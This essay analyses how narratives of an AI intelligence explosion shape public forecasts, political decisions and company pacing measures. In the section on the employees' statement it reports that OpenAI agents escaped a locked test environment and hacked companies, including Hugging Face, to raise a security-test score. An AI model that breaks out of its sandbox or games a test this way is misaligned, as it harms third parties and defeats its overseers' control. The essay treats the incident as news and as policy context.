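*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes an informal poll by AI Impacts in which Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round, 65% did not change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3%. An argument about the speed of AI progress was among the more effective, and an appeal to expert opinion was the least effective.

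The effect reversed in an earlier round that listed counterarguments below each argument, where 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which claimed that AI might threaten humanity but only explained that AI could contribute a lot to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, and the decoy's rating suggests that much of the change in estimates was noise. At most, the poll shows that a single short argument barely moves most people, and that it matters whether they also see counterarguments.

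Explosion narratives may be especially hard to get across. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death and misjudge exponential growth. Based on a test of messages with 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Misjudging exponential growth makes explosion narratives much harder to understand. If AI can do 1% of some kind of work and its share doubles every six months, it will do all of it in a little over three years, but many people who hear "1%" will expect it to take decades.

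None of these studies asked people to predict a date. To test whether "AI 2027" shortens its readers' timelines, researchers could randomly assign people to read it, "AI as Normal Technology" or an unrelated text, then ask everyone an identically worded question about dates several weeks later. A full-length scenario might have more effect than a paragraph in a poll, because readers spend hours with it and it gives them events to watch for.

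Without that comparison, most of the evidence is ambiguous. Participants in the 2023 survey who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of it, but people who already worry about a risk also read more about it. In an earlier survey that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, 548 online readers of an article about a poker-playing AI gave a median of 2039 for human-level AI, more than twenty years earlier than two groups of experts did. The coverage may have made these readers expect too much, or the article may have attracted people who were already enthusiastic about AI. The newspapers that mistook the most likely year in "AI 2027" for a median helped spread the date, but this doesn't show that readers believed it.

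### How the forecasts have done

Whether it would be bad for narratives to change people's expectations depends on how accurate those expectations were. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead. One cynical explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far away to be proved wrong during their career.

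Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan. This does not support another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave almost identical dates, which suggested that expertise did not improve the predictions. This finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Good and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups.

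Armstrong then grouped the predictions by the predictor's field. Overall, 36% of the predictions placed AI 10 to 25 years ahead, but this clustering was much stronger among AGI researchers (54%) and futurists (47%) than among other AI researchers (27%).

People who publish predictions are also unrepresentative of their peers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same collection, compares public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave dates about a decade later than the public statements, and the rest roughly matched them. This is consistent with people being more likely to announce surprising views. Readers who learn about AI mainly from essays and interviews will therefore tend to see earlier dates than researchers give in surveys.

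In the AI Impacts surveys, the typical respondent put machines that can do every task 45 years away in 2016, 37 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023. The old joke that AI is always twenty years away does not fit these answers, because the expected wait has shortened.

More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", published by Benjamin Todd in October 2026, evaluates 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark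 by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

Over that period, dismissing the companies' forecasts as self-interested would have led to worse predictions than trusting them slightly less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests something similar about people with short timelines. Half of the forecasters in that survey expected machines to do every task by 2030, 17 years earlier than the date from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Their median forecasts for 2025 were still close on most benchmarks, though about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

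One of the largest misses was in mathematics, where AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026. Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight, so nobody could sensibly predict when it would be solved. The researchers in the 2023 survey thought AI would need 27 years to solve long-standing problems of this kind. In 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

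These successes came in areas where progress is easy to measure, and often where a computer can check the answer. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to need 17 years to install the electrical wiring in a new house, and AI has had no comparable success there. Experts have not always been too cautious, either. Researchers in the later rounds gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016. Todd's result is a good reason to expect AI to beat the next benchmark sooner than most forecasters think, but a weaker reason to expect AGI sooner, because AGI also depends on the kinds of work that benchmarks leave out.

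## How governments and companies have acted on the narratives

People act on forecasts long before anyone can tell whether they were right. Sociologists have studied this since the 1990s in a field called the sociology of expectations. In his 1993 book *Promising Technology*, Harro van Lente described a cycle that turns promises into requirements. Researchers promise that a technology will do something valuable, and sponsors who believe them provide money and bring in allies. Once the promise appears in plans and budgets, the people who made it have to deliver, and their competitors have to respond in case it comes true. Mads Borup, van Lente and two colleagues reviewed the field in 2006 and argued that expectations help produce the technologies they describe. Chip companies, for example, used Moore's law as a schedule they had to keep.

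OpenAI's research goals fit this pattern. The company set itself a deadline when it publicly promised an automated research intern by September 2026, and it later said it had met the goal.

A warning can instead cause its own forecast to fail, if governments believe that an explosion will start in 2027 and respond by slowing AI development. That is a good reason to make such forecasts conditional on nobody intervening, as the AI Futures Project now does.

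### Belief in a decisive lead

Fisher and Severini warned that Vinge's belief in an unstoppable race can reinforce itself. A simple example shows how.

Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each can rush or go slowly. The chance of a disaster that destroys the whole prize is 2% if both go slowly, 10% if one rushes and 20% if both do. A company that rushes alone comes first, and otherwise the two have equal chances of coming first. The table shows what one company can expect to gain, depending on what it thinks first place is worth.

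| Belief | Both go slowly | It rushes alone | Its rival rushes alone | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner takes all 100 | 49 | 90 | 0 | 40 |
| First place is worth 52, second 48 | 49 | 46.8 | 43.2 | 40 |

A company that believes the winner takes everything should rush whatever its rival does, although both would do better by going slowly. Axios made this comparison to a prisoner's dilemma in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that believes second place is nearly as good should go slowly whatever its rival does, even though the technology is just as dangerous. Saying that a lead of a few months could become permanent encourages the belief that the winner takes everything.

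Some politicians see AI development as a race. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026 because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the proposed slowdown an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads other companies to race too.

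It is harder to show that a narrative changed a particular decision. The narrative may have caused the decision, justified something people already wanted to do, or merely been widely discussed at the time. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so the evidence consists of what the decision-makers wrote and what else was happening.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also called for long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed.

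The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. Its recommendation came five months after "Situational Awareness", in which Aschenbrenner also emphasized the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The timing doesn't prove that he influenced the commission, which exists to study competition with China and would have recommended spending on technology anyway. But rivalry alone doesn't explain why it singled out AGI. That choice makes sense only if the first country to get AGI gains a lead that others can't easily close, so the narrative probably led the commission to focus on AGI.

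Critics said the commission had offered little evidence that China's government was racing to build AGI. The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent because it shows that belief in a rival can sustain a race after the rival has dropped out. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but Germany had given up any serious attempt to build one by 1942, and the Americans continued after they learned this.

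The recommendation was not binding, and two years later Congress still had not passed a federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

### "Already next year"

In a speech to the EU's annual budget conference in May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that during the previous budget negotiations, people had not expected AI to "approach human reasoning" until about 2050. She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (quoted in Negele, Juijn and colleagues, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, 2025).

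Researchers' forecasts had moved much less. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. "Approach human reasoning" is a lower bar than doing every task, but she did not define the phrase or give a source.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the European Commission for evidence supporting Ursula von der Leyen's claim about AI progress. The Commission cited public statements by the heads of AI and chip companies, including Amodei and Altman. In November 2025, a group of scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim, which they said was based on marketing rather than science.

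They were right about the evidence, since a remark by a chief executive with shares to sell is a poor basis for an official forecast. But the forecast has held up better than they expected. As Alberto mentions, AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, so it has arguably approached human reasoning in mathematics, though not in every field. The forecast is also so vague that it could hardly be proved wrong.

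Here the narrative justified a policy more than it caused one. Von der Leyen was arguing for a budget that could respond quickly to change, and she could have made that case with the war in Ukraine or the price of energy. But once a president has said this in public, others can ask what she is doing about it. Negele and colleagues open with her sentence and recommend that she commission a report on how Europe should prepare for AGI, which they think could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. This is a small example of van Lente's cycle, although companies made the promise and the pressure fell on a government.

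### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints in full. They wrote that their companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that AI might then improve too fast for people to understand or control it. They added that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

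A copy of the list made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division were among the signatories. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

An incident that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier is an obvious rival explanation for the statement. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a security test. The incident was clearly part of the cause for Altman, who told an interviewer that the company might have to pace development so that society could adapt. Axios reports that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

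The signatories don't mention the incident in their text. More than a thousand people had signed by the first day, so much of the organising had probably been done before the news broke, though the incident may have persuaded some of them. Their argument also depends on the feedback loop. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, break it into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and an option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. If the first claim were false, there would be nothing to slow down. Of all the decisions in this section, this is the one most plausibly caused by the idea of an intelligence explosion. But the signatories had also watched AI take over parts of their own work, so they encountered the idea in their jobs as well as in a story.

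Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, are unsure how likely the danger is. They favour preparations that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated, which is roughly what the employees asked for.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been improving "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. His second reason was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

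He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believed that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. He proposed a legal speed limit to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement or understanding. Under one version, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to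 improve later ones.

The AI Futures Project put these measures into its model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median delays:

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
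| 60 to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | about 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

The first figure is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. The company can use better algorithms found in December in the delayed run in January. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. All the estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longest wait generously assume that companies would apply that wait to every small improvement in a model.

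Amodei had called the six-week delay "substantial", arguing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He and Lifland could both be right, since the delay may be a real sacrifice in a close race and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

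The narrative probably had some influence on the delay, because Amodei's September essay named self-improvement as his first concern, but the public evidence shows more clearly that he used the narrative to justify the delay. He said that no specific incident had prompted it and that the time would go into security and alignment. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, which said the purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft. A company might want to do that even if it didn't expect an intelligence explosion.

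The same blogger complains that no outsider saw the original schedule, so no outsider can check how long the delay was. The criticism is fair, though a false statement in a prospectus would have carried legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day, but a major index provider was adding the company that day and index funds had to buy, so the rise is not good evidence that investors were rewarding the essay.

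### A legal limit on the pace

By December 2026, Congress was considering several AI bills, most of them prompted at least as much by the summer's incidents as by any theory. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes one, the Stop Rogue AI Act, whose sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack. The bill would have a federal agency develop ways to find and control AI agents. Legislators could want that without expecting an intelligence explosion, so the narrative accompanied the bill but did not prompt it.

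The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rank it as one of the two strongest AI bills so far. Most safety laws regulate what a product does. A government has little reason to regulate how quickly products improve unless it thinks the speed itself is dangerous. The sponsors may have had several motives, but this power comes from the argument that AI could advance too fast to control, which company scientists had repeated in that September's white paper.

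Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if that happened in January 2027, they would begin in the summer of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By that forecast, the speed limit would start after the acceleration it was meant to control. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, there would be plenty of time. A legislator who accepts the argument for the limit therefore also has to take a position on timelines, and the draft seems to assume fairly long ones.

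It may never become law. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also wondered when an industry's leaders had ever before asked for regulation that could bankrupt them.

### Whom the story serves

Many critics answer Trump's question by saying that the leaders expect to benefit. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that talk of superintelligence diverts attention from the few companies that control most of the computing power. As a result, he says, governments spend their effort on machines that don't exist, the largest companies escape other regulation by presenting themselves as the only ones able to keep AI safe, and the public accepts present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

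He wrote in November 2025 that recursive self-improvement had never been observed. A year later, METR found that AI was substantially speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which weakens that part of his case. But his argument about power doesn't depend on it. If AI companies are close to automating research, their control of the chips matters more.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold, poorly supported claims about growth and little interest in who owns the infrastructure. They worry about a habit that the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised, in which an author begins with "if this were possible" and soon treats the possibility as something governments must act on now. They also believe that catastrophic narratives have already locked in some policies. Their examples include a 2023 speech in which von der Leyen repeated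 a warning about extinction, and SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed.

These examples show that the narrative reached politicians, but not that it displaced other concerns, and a failed bill has little lasting effect on policy. Bareis and colleagues also cite Trump's alliance with Elon Musk as a striking case of the narrative's power, which is hard to reconcile with Trump calling it a hoax. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no sign that such warnings distract ordinary readers from present harms. Legislators might still be distracted, because their time is limited and every hearing on superintelligence takes the place of a hearing on something else.

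Better evidence supports the charge that companies use the story for their own benefit. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge, no other federal agency could intervene, and the companies could pay their own evaluators. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

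Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought Anthropic's bill might make it even harder to stop a dangerous model, and that the company's business interests seemed to have won. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had done, though weaker than a rival bill. Six weeks later, perhaps partly in response to the criticism, Amodei took a stricter position in an essay, writing that a federal law should mostly leave states free to go further and that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued.

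The main reply to the critics is that the companies no longer control how people use the story. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's response to Amodei: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Neither proposal would help Anthropic sell its products. Casar, Sanders and Lifland start from the companies' claims about self-improving AI and conclude that the companies should not be allowed to continue.

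This answers the claim that the narrative exists to protect the industry, but regulatory capture is still a danger. Strict rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply. The FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, would tie audits to a company's revenue and resources, which should spare small developers some of the cost. A ban on superintelligence would also let today's largest companies keep their chips, customers and existing models, so anyone worried about concentrated power would still need competition law.
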